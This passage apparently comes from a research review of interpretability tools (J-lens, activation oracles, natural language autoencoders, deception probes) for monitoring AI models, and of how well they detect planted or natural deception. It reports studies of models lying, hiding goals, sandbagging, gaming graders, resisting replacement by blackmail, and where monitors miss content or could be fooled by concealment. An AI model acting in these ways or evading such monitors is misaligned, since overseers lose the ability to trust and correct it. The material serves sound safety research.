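A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough J-lens directions can add up to almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as everything one can build from a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, adding another J-lens direction beyond that point typically improves the approximation no more than adding a random one.

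People often quote the J-space as less than a tenth of the model's activity. The paper has three small percentages, each for a different quantity:

| Quantity | J-lens directions used | Share in the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of ordinary activations, beyond what random directions explain | About 25 | Under 10% |
| Variance of a concept's average activation | 16 | 6–7% (median) |
| Variance of a probe for an unspoken intermediate step | 25 | 10–15% |

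The second row comes from the experiment described earlier, in which a component with 6–7% of a concept's variance controlled which concept the model named. The third comes from a similar test of reasoning on 90 two-step questions. Swapping only the J-space parts of two concepts' probes, such as those for "China" and "France", changed the answer accordingly in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held at least 85% of the variance, did so in 28%. That fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back into it.

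A different deletion breaks multi-step reasoning. At each token, across a band of layers, Gurnee and colleagues removed the stream's components along the ten most active J-lens directions. They spared the directions for the model's ten most likely next words, so that the deletion wouldn't simply prevent the model from giving its answer. With the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance hardly fell on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a given passage. On translation, summaries and analogies, it dropped well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on math problems held up much better when the model could write out its steps.

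The under-10% figure covers about 25 directions at a single layer, minus a random baseline, while this deletion removes ten directions at many layers in succession. The experiments support the claim that a few directions with little variance carry much of the intermediate reasoning, but not that removing less than a tenth of the activation destroys it. Some of these directions' effect comes from how the researchers chose them, since a J-lens direction is by definition one that affects what the model writes, though this doesn't explain why deleting them would spare some tasks and ruin others.

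Twenty-five active directions also represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts, because related tokens appear together. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens already listed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". A list of 25 tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 128,000 would convey about 340 bits, so the lens's list conveys less. When the model read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of those words were present at any point across all the middle layers combined, and one or two at any single layer.

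### Whether a monitor needs the rest

The J-space is a promising place to look for sabotage that requires reasoning. A model needs several steps to work out that a password file is bait and what to do about it. Evidence from two-step questions suggests that many of the steps it doesn't write down pass through J-lens directions.

Much of a model's internal state does not appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width and had it continue them. The model broke its own lines in about the right place, which requires some record of the width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When they asked the model for the width of one such passage, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from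 46 to 65. The model evidently had the information in both cases, but it was visible in the lens only when the model was asked for the width.

A dishonest habit might be like the line breaks. If training has rewarded a model thousands of times for slightly distorting the truth in a certain kind of report, the model may no longer need to deliberate about it. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Conversely, the lens may list a concept that plays no part in what the model is doing. When the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens, but replacing it with "French" left the continuation in Spanish.

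The J-space therefore probably deserves more of a monitor's attention than its variance suggests, at least for plans that are new to the model. For practiced behavior, a probe trained on examples of that behavior will probably work better, because it doesn't depend on the model being ready to put the content into words.

### Disputes over the workspace

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its activity available to many specialized processes at once, and that this selection is what people can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues found similar properties in the J-space, but acknowledge that they have not shown that the model has separate specialized modules, and that a transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), an invited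 commentary by two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describes several close similarities and their limits, and proposes further tests.

Nanda prefers the term "working memory" for what the lens reads. A model that solves a problem in several steps has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and if many circuits use them, it is efficient to store each concept in a consistent direction. He thinks the lens only roughly approximates this memory, so it will miss some concepts and falsely detect others. He finds it clearly useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behavior, but less so for confirming them. He also thinks the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions, but warns against reading too much into interpretations made after the fact.

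He did look for a simpler explanation of the two-step results. Perhaps the model never represents France on its way from champagne to Paris, and instead combines a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital city". Swapping France for another country would then change the answer only because it also brings in part of the representation of the other capital, so it should take effect at the same depth as swapping the capitals. In Claude, the country swap took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, which favors a real intermediate step. The evidence is less clear in Qwen, where Nanda's group found the two swaps about equally effective on some prompts.

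Results on other models are mixed. *J-Lens*, a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 is old and very small, and may do little multi-step reasoning for a lens to find. A commenter on Nanda's review reported testing a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 as a detector, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that only weighted words, but the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set beforehand.

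The border of the J-space is also somewhat arbitrary. In a small study of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, Viswanath divided concept directions into a J-space part and a remainder. As the J-space included more J-lens directions, the model's ability to report an implanted concept rose smoothly, with no sharp cutoff. A natural language autoencoder could name concepts implanted outside the J-space that the model couldn't report. This suggests that the two readers miss different concepts, though implanted concepts may behave differently from natural ones.

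### Contents that no single token names

The J-lens can only name concepts that have their own token in its vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attempt to hijack a model with instructions hidden in its input, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the user has to recognize that the two belong together. Many models split the number 22 into two tokens, though they may well represent it with a single direction. In tests that swapped one country, month, animal or number for another, numbers appeared most weakly in the lens, and swapping them often failed.

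This readout's vocabulary depends partly on the tokenizer, which developers design for other reasons. Qwen's tokenizer includes Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" as single tokens. Nanda's group noticed these tokens in the lens when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. Pushing the activations away from them made the model worse at choosing the right interpretation. An English-speaking model may represent the same idea without having a token that would show it. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to derive directions for longer phrases.

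It is also hard to tell from a list of tokens how the concepts relate. If the lens shows "user", "suspects" and "test", this could mean that the user suspects a test or that the model suspects the user of running one. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) examines whether readouts show which concept fills which role, using Qwen 3.6-27B and two versions of Gemma 3. In its attempt to calibrate the strength of exchanges between two names, the probability of the other name rose by at most 0.0048, less than a tenth of the minimum set for the test. Exchanges that redirect Claude's answers may have very little effect in other models.

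### Activation oracles

An activation oracle can state a relation in a full sentence. To train one, researchers run the target model on texts whose relevant properties they know, for instance because the instructions specify the topic, and save the activations. They insert these into a copy of the model in place of a placeholder token's representation, add a question such as "What is the assistant about to discuss?", and train the copy to give the known answer. They hope the copy will then answer questions about information in the activations that nobody has labeled.

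The first widely used oracles were trained on about a million examples. About 60,000 were questions with answers, 300,000 trained the oracles to recover the model's hidden instructions, and 600,000 trained them to predict words just before or after the activation. Most of the training rewarded recovering nearby text, so text inversion remains a concern.

An oracle has no overall coverage score. Researchers can measure how often it answers a given question correctly, but the result applies only to that question and can depend on its wording. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles of their own and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. They used a single narrow set of questions, so better training might help.

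In the study that gave an oracle problems with and without missing information, the researchers also asked it about 33 reasoning transcripts in mathematics, physics and logic. A judge model rated 49.4% of its answers vague or generic. An answer such as "The model is working through a problem" is true of all 33 transcripts, so it conveys zero bits about which one it describes. If accuracy is the only measure, an oracle can score well by giving vague answers. The identification test avoids this problem because a vague answer fits the wrong candidates as well as the right one.

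Other answers are clearly invented. When the same researchers asked the oracle what number a model was about to give, it kept answering 10 and 12, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. They didn't check whether the correct number was among the oracle's next most likely answers. One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles explained a model's answer about bypassing electronic locks with a theory about memorable brand names. Such inventions are hard to spot because the question already suggests a plausible answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the model has inferred that the user speaks Russian can say yes without reading anything from the model's internal state.

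### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a placeholder token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation's list of numbers. During training, the reconstructor learns by regression to get closer to the original activation, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. For their open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation and receives more reward for those that lead to a closer reconstruction.

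This objective doesn't require readable text. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled strings that the reconstructor could use increasingly well. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalize the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting point.

Researchers can also run the reconstructor on edited text. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break gave "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that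 the explanation contained information the model used.

The finished NLAs explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. The initial training on summaries alone gives 0.3 to 0.4, although Opus 4.5 wrote those summaries without seeing any activations. A good description of the text therefore seems to be enough to get about half of the final score. The score also covers only one layer, and it ignores the length of each activation because the researchers scale all activations to length 1.

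### Why a score of 0.7 is not 70% of the information

Rate-distortion theory gives the smallest error one can achieve with a limited number of bits. Suppose that an activation has d independent dimensions with equal variance, and that the values in each follow a bell curve. With R bits in total, the largest fraction of variance that anyone can explain is

1 − 2^(−2R/d).

For 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, a message of 500 bits gives

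1 − 2^(−1000/4096) ≈ 0.16.

No verbalizer, however clever, could do better than 16% under these conditions.

But NLA explanations can have up to about 500 tokens, and a token can carry more than one bit. At four characters per token and the 1.12 to 1.4 bits per character cited earlier for English, 500 tokens carry about 2,500 bits, which raises the limit to 57%. Explaining 70% would take at least 3,600 bits, more than ordinary English of that length can convey. Some of an explanation's bits also reflect only the choice of phrasing, not the content, because the verbalizer samples its words at random.

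A score of 0.7 therefore suggests that the variance is spread very unevenly or has some other strong pattern that a short text can exploit. For example, suppose that 100 of the 4,096 dimensions hold 75% of the variance. Spending all 500 bits on these, or 5 bits each, leaves only a thousandth of their variance unexplained. The overall score is about 0.75, and the text conveys nothing about the other 3,996 dimensions. One of those could hold the model's suspicion that it is being tested. (The enormous activations that dominate some dictionaries' scores are probably not the main cause here, because scaling every activation to length 1 largely removes their advantage.)

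Even if the variance were evenly spread, explaining 70% of it wouldn't mean conveying 70% of the information. By the formula, explaining 70% requires 0.87 bits per dimension and explaining 99% requires 3.3, so a text that reaches 70% has conveyed about a quarter of the bits needed for 99%. There is no total to take a percentage of, because the number of bits needed grows without limit as the error approaches zero.

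A team can test whether an NLA covers particular content by comparing probes on the original activations with probes on the reconstructions, as it would for a dictionary. Even if the probes do equally well, the team should check that a person could find the content in the text.

### Sound themes and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations' claims about the text the model was reading, since these can be compared with the text itself. They extracted each claim and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge it, which it did fairly reliably. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage about Korean royal records, for example, an explanation might correctly give the theme as the Joseon dynasty but also mention the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that the passage doesn't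 name.

The share of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training while the variance explained rose, so a better reconstruction score doesn't indicate more truthful explanations. Deleting claims one at a time helps explain why. Removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but removing a false claim related to the text hurt it more than removing an unrelated false claim. For example, naming the wrong Korean chronicle still brings the reconstructor close to the right activation, so training rewards it. The differences were too noisy to use the reconstructor to fact-check individual claims.

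Repetition is a more practical guide. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that came up at several of them were more likely to be true. They therefore looked for recurring themes in the explanations and gave little weight to details that appeared only once. However, the repetitions are not independent evidence, because neighboring activations are similar and the verbalizer is the same each time, so a bias in the verbalizer would be repeated too. A useful check is to count how often the same claim appears in unrelated sessions.

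All of these results concern claims about the text. The error rate for claims about a model's thinking is unknown, because nobody can directly check whether a model "feels that the scenario is constructed". That rate could be higher than the rate for claims about the text, because the verbalizer's initial training included guesses by Opus 4.5 about what a model would be attending to.

### Tests for hidden codes

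The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carries hidden meaning. The explanation would then be an accurate message that only the reconstructor could read. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations while keeping their meaning and measured how much the reconstruction score fell. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening the explanations to two or three sentences, or removing contradictions, lowered it substantially, but those changes also remove ordinary content, so the larger drop is not good evidence of a code.

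These tests would catch a code in the wording or order, but a code in the choice of subject would survive paraphrase and translation. If the verbalizer mentioned a Korean king whenever the model was uncertain, a French translation would mention him too. Detecting such a code would require checking whether false claims predict something about the model's state that their words don't express. More training could also make codes more likely. The writing got steadily worse during training, though agreement with the features of sparse dictionaries remained strong.

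### Cost and the choice of tokens

Comparisons between verbal readers have to account for how much each one writes, because a longer explanation has more chances to mention the right word. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests several readers on content that a text implies but never states, using 102 short passages about an unnamed concept and 92 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step. Its own method generates texts that activate a direction as strongly as possible and infers the direction's meaning from them. The method named the hidden concept significantly more often than a J-lens at one layer, and at least as often as a J-lens that pooled the top ten tokens from eight layers. The NLA named more of the concepts than the new method did, but its explanations were four times as long. A fair comparison would give every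 reader the same number of words and count wrong concepts as well as right ones.

The choice of reader for continuous monitoring depends largely on how much computation each one needs. A J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer at each token, which is practical throughout a session. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so covering a 10,000-token session at one layer would produce 5 million tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer than that impractical.

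Users therefore apply NLAs to a sample of tokens. In their tests for evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 tokens at random from each response. If some content is readable at only 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 will miss it 61% of the time, even with a perfect reader. Reducing that to 5% would take about 300 tokens. A better plan is to run a low-compute lens or a probe on every token, then use the NLA where either gives an unusual result and on some random tokens in case both miss something.

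## Testing monitors on safety-relevant content known to be present

If a natural language autoencoder reports no sign that a model suspects a test, the model may have had no suspicion, or the reader may have missed it. To find out how often a monitor misses something, a team needs sessions in which the content is known to be present. Five kinds of content cover most of what safety teams look for:

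| Content | Example | How a team can try to make it present |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive | The model reports a result that it believes is false | Pressure the model into a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right |
| Awareness of being tested | The model takes the open password file for bait | Compare tests with ordinary use, or make a test more realistic |
| Reasoning about a grader | The model disguises a shortcut so that it still scores well | Offer a reward that conflicts with the user's request |
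| Hidden goal | The model steers customers toward one supplier and denies it | Train the goal into the model |
| Dangerous knowledge in use | The model helps with a cyberattack, or denies knowledge it has | Use requests that people can judge from the text, or questions the model can answer |

### The problem of ground truth

Most of these contents involve a belief, and nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. Suppose a team trains a model to say that the sky is green. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that the model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the statement, or it may produce the words as a reflex. In those cases, a lie detector is right not to flag the statement, but the test counts this as a miss.

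*Model organisms* are models that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The developers of one family, designed to underperform on purpose, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Asking a model about its traits isn't a reliable check either. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, on which researchers have built many organisms, confessed to four hidden habits it doesn't have on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%.

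To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a team has to detect the belief, which is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can detect.

Cooney and colleagues accepted this limit and trained 13 organisms that state their hidden belief in the chain of thought and deny it in the answer. To check that the organisms had learned more than the trained phrases, they gave them new tasks that depend on the belief. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman should choose feminine forms when it translates the user's sentence into French. The organisms built on the better of two base models behaved as intended in 78% of these tasks. This is fairly good evidence of a belief, but using only organisms that state the belief in their chain of thought favors monitors that read the chain of thought.

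### Planted words and goals

The simplest content to plant in a model is a secret word. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested an oracle that reads a model's activations on 20 models that give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle was not trained on activations from such models, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another model, which follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On that second task, prompting the model to complete a phrase such as "The secret is" worked better than reading its activations.

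Bersia and Gaintseva had much more success with the word-hiding models described earlier, at least when the model was giving a hint. They used a different base model and fewer words, but the hints probably helped too, because a model has to represent the secret word to write a useful one. Karvonen and colleagues instead took activations from prompts that tried to elicit the secret. A monitor may therefore read a secret much better while the model is using it.

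Every model in these tests had a secret, so the scores don't show how often an oracle would report a secret in a model that has none. An oracle can also infer something that the model hasn't, such as, in Anthropic's example, that a user is Irish.

Finding a hidden goal is harder without knowing what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to discover the reason for the odd behavior. Agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12–15% of runs without seeing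 the training data, while agents without one succeeded in under 3%.

The NLA's output sometimes named the invented study outright. The study wasn't in the NLA's training data, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had learned about it. The layer mattered a great deal. An NLA reading a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while one two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. Sparse dictionaries did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting the habits.

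If runs were independent, ten of them would have a 72–80% chance of including at least one success, though someone would still have to identify the correct report. The NLA also did not help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the documents, found them almost immediately and gained nothing from an NLA.

### Denials that are true or false

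A denial makes a good test because its wording can be the same whether it is true or false. Cooney and colleagues asked their organisms about hidden goals, including goals the organisms didn't have. They scored detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where chance is 0.5. On prompted lies, two activation probes had median scores of 0.85 and 0.81. On the organisms, these fell to 0.52 and 0.65. A monitor that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because of how the researchers selected the cases.

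Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same kinds of organism. Their probes read several layers and many tokens, and were trained on 163,016 transcripts. Nearly all the falsehoods in these transcripts contradict either something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so they could be labeled without knowing what a particular model believes. The paper tested eight organisms, including one of its own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last.

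Much of what the earlier probes missed was therefore probably in the activations, where a better probe could find it. But a simpler method did equally well without using activations. The researchers asked each organism whether it had been truthful, then compared the probabilities it assigned to an admission and a denial. The median AUROC was 0.913 with this method and 0.908 with the probe. So the results on these organisms don't show that a team needs activations to detect a hidden goal.

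The organism with the lowest score deliberately does badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it may not believe it has this goal when asked out of context. In support, they report that the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behavior. The explanation is plausible, but if a team explained every miss this way, no result could count as a failure of its probe.

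Their own model organism promotes a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, with a 2% false-alarm rate. When the model denied the same goal to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. A team that audited only the free version would probably have found nothing, because a probe reads what is active in a session, and that may not include everything the model has learned to do.

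### Why planted content may be easier to read

Planting safety-relevant content in a model usually requires training it on a narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training strongly biases a model's activations, so that simple tools can reveal what the training was about. A monitor that does well on a model trained this way may be detecting the traces of that training. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training, while the model was learning many other things, might not leave comparable traces.

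Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by mixing ordinary chat data into the training, up to 90% for some models. They also audited six models that had learned to give bad advice, for example on risky investments. However, the oracle received the difference between the activations before and after this training, and identifying the subject of the training counted as success. Only one of the six models had become broadly misaligned. An auditor looking for a goal that arose in ordinary training may have no clean earlier model to compare with and no narrow subject to identify.

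Results on content that nobody planted are mixed. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test of an oracle on questions about personal conflicts, where a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed the model's answer. The model's written reasoning justified the new answer without mentioning the hint. The oracle barely distinguished these cases from uninfluenced ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55, or 0.60 when it received the whole response. A probe scored 0.77, but on its training data. The same researchers tested the oracle on questions about which some Chinese models lie for political reasons. It answered equally well or better without activations, because it was a copy of the same model and already contained the facts.

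Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes detected political falsehoods of this kind with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. No experimenter had planted these falsehoods, so the result is good evidence that at least some naturally occurring deception is readable. But the researchers made the test easier by keeping only answers that a judge model rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful.

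Planted lies can also be harder to read than natural ones if the organism produces them by reflex and has no belief to detect. Results from organisms therefore don't set a reliable upper or lower limit on how readable natural content is. Narrow training can make any reader look good, so a high score on an organism should count for less than the same score on content that arose in ordinary training.

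### Test awareness under changed conditions

Even if a belief is unobservable, researchers can make it more or less likely and check whether the readout changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. An NLA described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response, and a grader model looked for descriptions of the situation as a test. One such description was enough to flag the whole transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97%.

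| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary coding sessions in Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

Both flagged Claude Code sessions were about designing evaluations. The flagged share exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. With only 50 ordinary coding sessions, the true share for such sessions could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so evaluations just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

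The researchers also added a direction for "this is a test" to the activations. This raised the flagged share on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered the share. In another test, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on each, although several of the differences could be noise.

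Each comparison has a different weakness. Tests and real requests differ in their text, and some descriptions of SWE-bench activations named the benchmark, which a model could also do from the text alone. Adding a direction leaves the prompt unchanged, so a reader that only reconstructed the prompt wouldn't respond to it. But the added direction is planted content, so the NLA may find it easier to read than a suspicion the model formed on its own. Together, the three comparisons make it likely that the NLA detects real test awareness, but they don't show how much of it the NLA detects.

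Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the percentages are not calibrated. A share of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and the rule that one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript is arbitrary. The percentages also depend heavily on how many tokens are read per transcript. If flagged descriptions occurred independently and equally often in every transcript, the 26% for SWE-bench would correspond to about one flagged description in 170. Reading 200 tokens per transcript instead of 50 would then raise the 26% to 70%, and the 4% for Claude Code to 15%, with no change in the model.

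The NLA clearly missed some of the model's awareness of being tested in an evaluation where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model's responses mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the NLA's descriptions did. This is partly because the NLA read so few tokens, but its descriptions of the tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either. A response that states this suspicion is about as close to a known positive as researchers can get, so this failure deserves more weight than one evaluation among 16 normally would.

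### Reasoning about graders and reporting false results

The same researchers tested a case in which the model's behavior showed it was using information about a reward. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When hidden instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number instead and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward and that this might be an alignment test.

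The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and used the edit to alter the model's activations, as in the couplet test. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind, so the information the NLA found probably influenced the answer. But the original behavior was fragile and did not appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

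A less artificial case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing about misleading one. The case shows that an NLA can help find things to investigate, but it can't contribute to a detection rate because nobody knows what the model was thinking.

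Intent is particularly hard to establish. In another test, a calculation tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. A monitor that only searched the descriptions for the word "deception" would have wrongly flagged the session as planned deception.

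### Computation with a known intermediate step

Researchers can establish ground truth more firmly for arithmetic than for a model's beliefs. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, a model normally has to retrieve 74 and 6 to get 80. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put meaningless *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots, between a question like this and the answer, so the text didn't show any intermediate steps. Two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answered more questions correctly with the filler. On small systems of equations, for example, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%.

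Brauer and colleagues applied a logit lens to the activations at each filler token, using layers in the second half of the network. They subtracted each token's average score across examples, which removes tokens that always rank high, and added up the remaining scores. A judge model received the top 50 tokens without the question or the answer and guessed which numbers or concepts the tested model had been working with. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V3 on questions that it answered correctly.

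| Task | Intermediate content in the top two tokens | In the best judge's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add to it | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Recall two numbers and add them (both required) | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Find a letter in an unstated name | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Solve a system of equations | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The judge may be working out the content itself. When the researchers left only numbers in the list, the judge's score on the two-number task fell to 36.4%, about the same as with no judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the judge still scored 39.2%, presumably because a word such as "tungsten" is enough to work out 74. As Brauer and colleagues conclude, the judge therefore mostly selects numbers that are in the list, but some of its success probably comes from its own knowledge. The system of equations contains no such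 words, so its 82% is the result least affected by that knowledge.

The model also uses the information stored at the filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues copied this information from the run for one question into the run for another, where the number to recall was different. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible outputs, and it became the model's answer 13% of the time. In the two-number task, the effect came almost entirely from the few positions where the lens had found the relevant number.

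The readout can also show where a calculation went wrong. When the model got a sum wrong, the two numbers were usually visible but the total was not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

The 82–94% range for the best judge applies only to tasks that the researchers chose because each intermediate step has a name. The method can't detect computation in attention patterns, and it has the usual limits of a lens that lists single tokens. A good judge might infer a goal or an intention to deceive from related words, but the study didn't test this. Its finding that meaningless text doesn't necessarily make reasoning unreadable is encouraging, but it gives no basis for estimating how well monitors can read plans or motives.

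### Deception probes at a low false-alarm rate

A monitor that runs on millions of sessions can flag only a small fraction of the harmless ones, so the useful figure is the share of harmful sessions it catches at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. AUROC is less useful because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates too high to use in practice.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that AUROC, an average over all false-alarm rates, can be misleading. Its probe for falsification, where an agent fakes its results, had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the same AUROC, it would have caught about 71% if its scores followed bell curves of equal spread. The probe read the activations of a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what Google's Gemini had done. It therefore measured how GLM-4.7-Flash represented the faked results, and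 could not detect Gemini's internal state when Gemini faked them.

Small errors in setting the threshold can also inflate a probe's measured detection rate. In 2025, Apollo Research reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers in a role-playing test at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, pooled across all answers, instead of one score per answer. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

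*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared six detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. No detector caught more than 47% of any model's lies when thresholds were set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers. Some of the labels may be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check one of the benchmark's datasets, it disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the responses labeled as lies.

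| Monitor and test | False-alarm rate | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's probe on role-playing, corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 1% | 73.2% |
| Best of six detectors on Liars' Bench, Al Zami and colleagues | 1% | 47% |
| Falsification probe, *AgentDecept* | 1% | 18.9% |
| The same probe | 2% | 56.8% |

One dataset in Liars' Bench asks models whether they know the answers to hazardous questions, and the lies are mostly denials by a model that does know. In the Llama data, a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." They looked for a direction in the activations that distinguishes questions a model can answer from questions nobody can, with the same scripted denial after each. This direction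 separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. The questions still differed between the two groups, so this test controls only for the wording of the reply.

Probes look better as monitors of sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. In one set of environments, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. The text monitors had access to the agents' actions but not their reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's sabotage steps than a text monitor based on Kimi K3 did.

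This is a strong result, but the researchers set the thresholds on the same data they used for testing. To avoid false alarms in long sessions, they also had to insert a specific question after each step, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", and read the activations at the reply. A team that doesn't know what form sabotage will take can't tailor its question so closely. No model in the tests covered so far was trained to conceal its internal state from monitors, and deliberate concealment could make detection harder.

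### Misuse probes in production systems

The ground-truth problem is smaller for misuse by users, because people can usually judge from the text whether a request or an answer helps with an attack. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small probe that Reflection AI built to detect when its own model, Beam, is being used for cyberattacks. The probe was trained on over a million labeled passages from agent sessions. It keeps a running memory of the conversation and gives a score at every token. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on Kimi K3.

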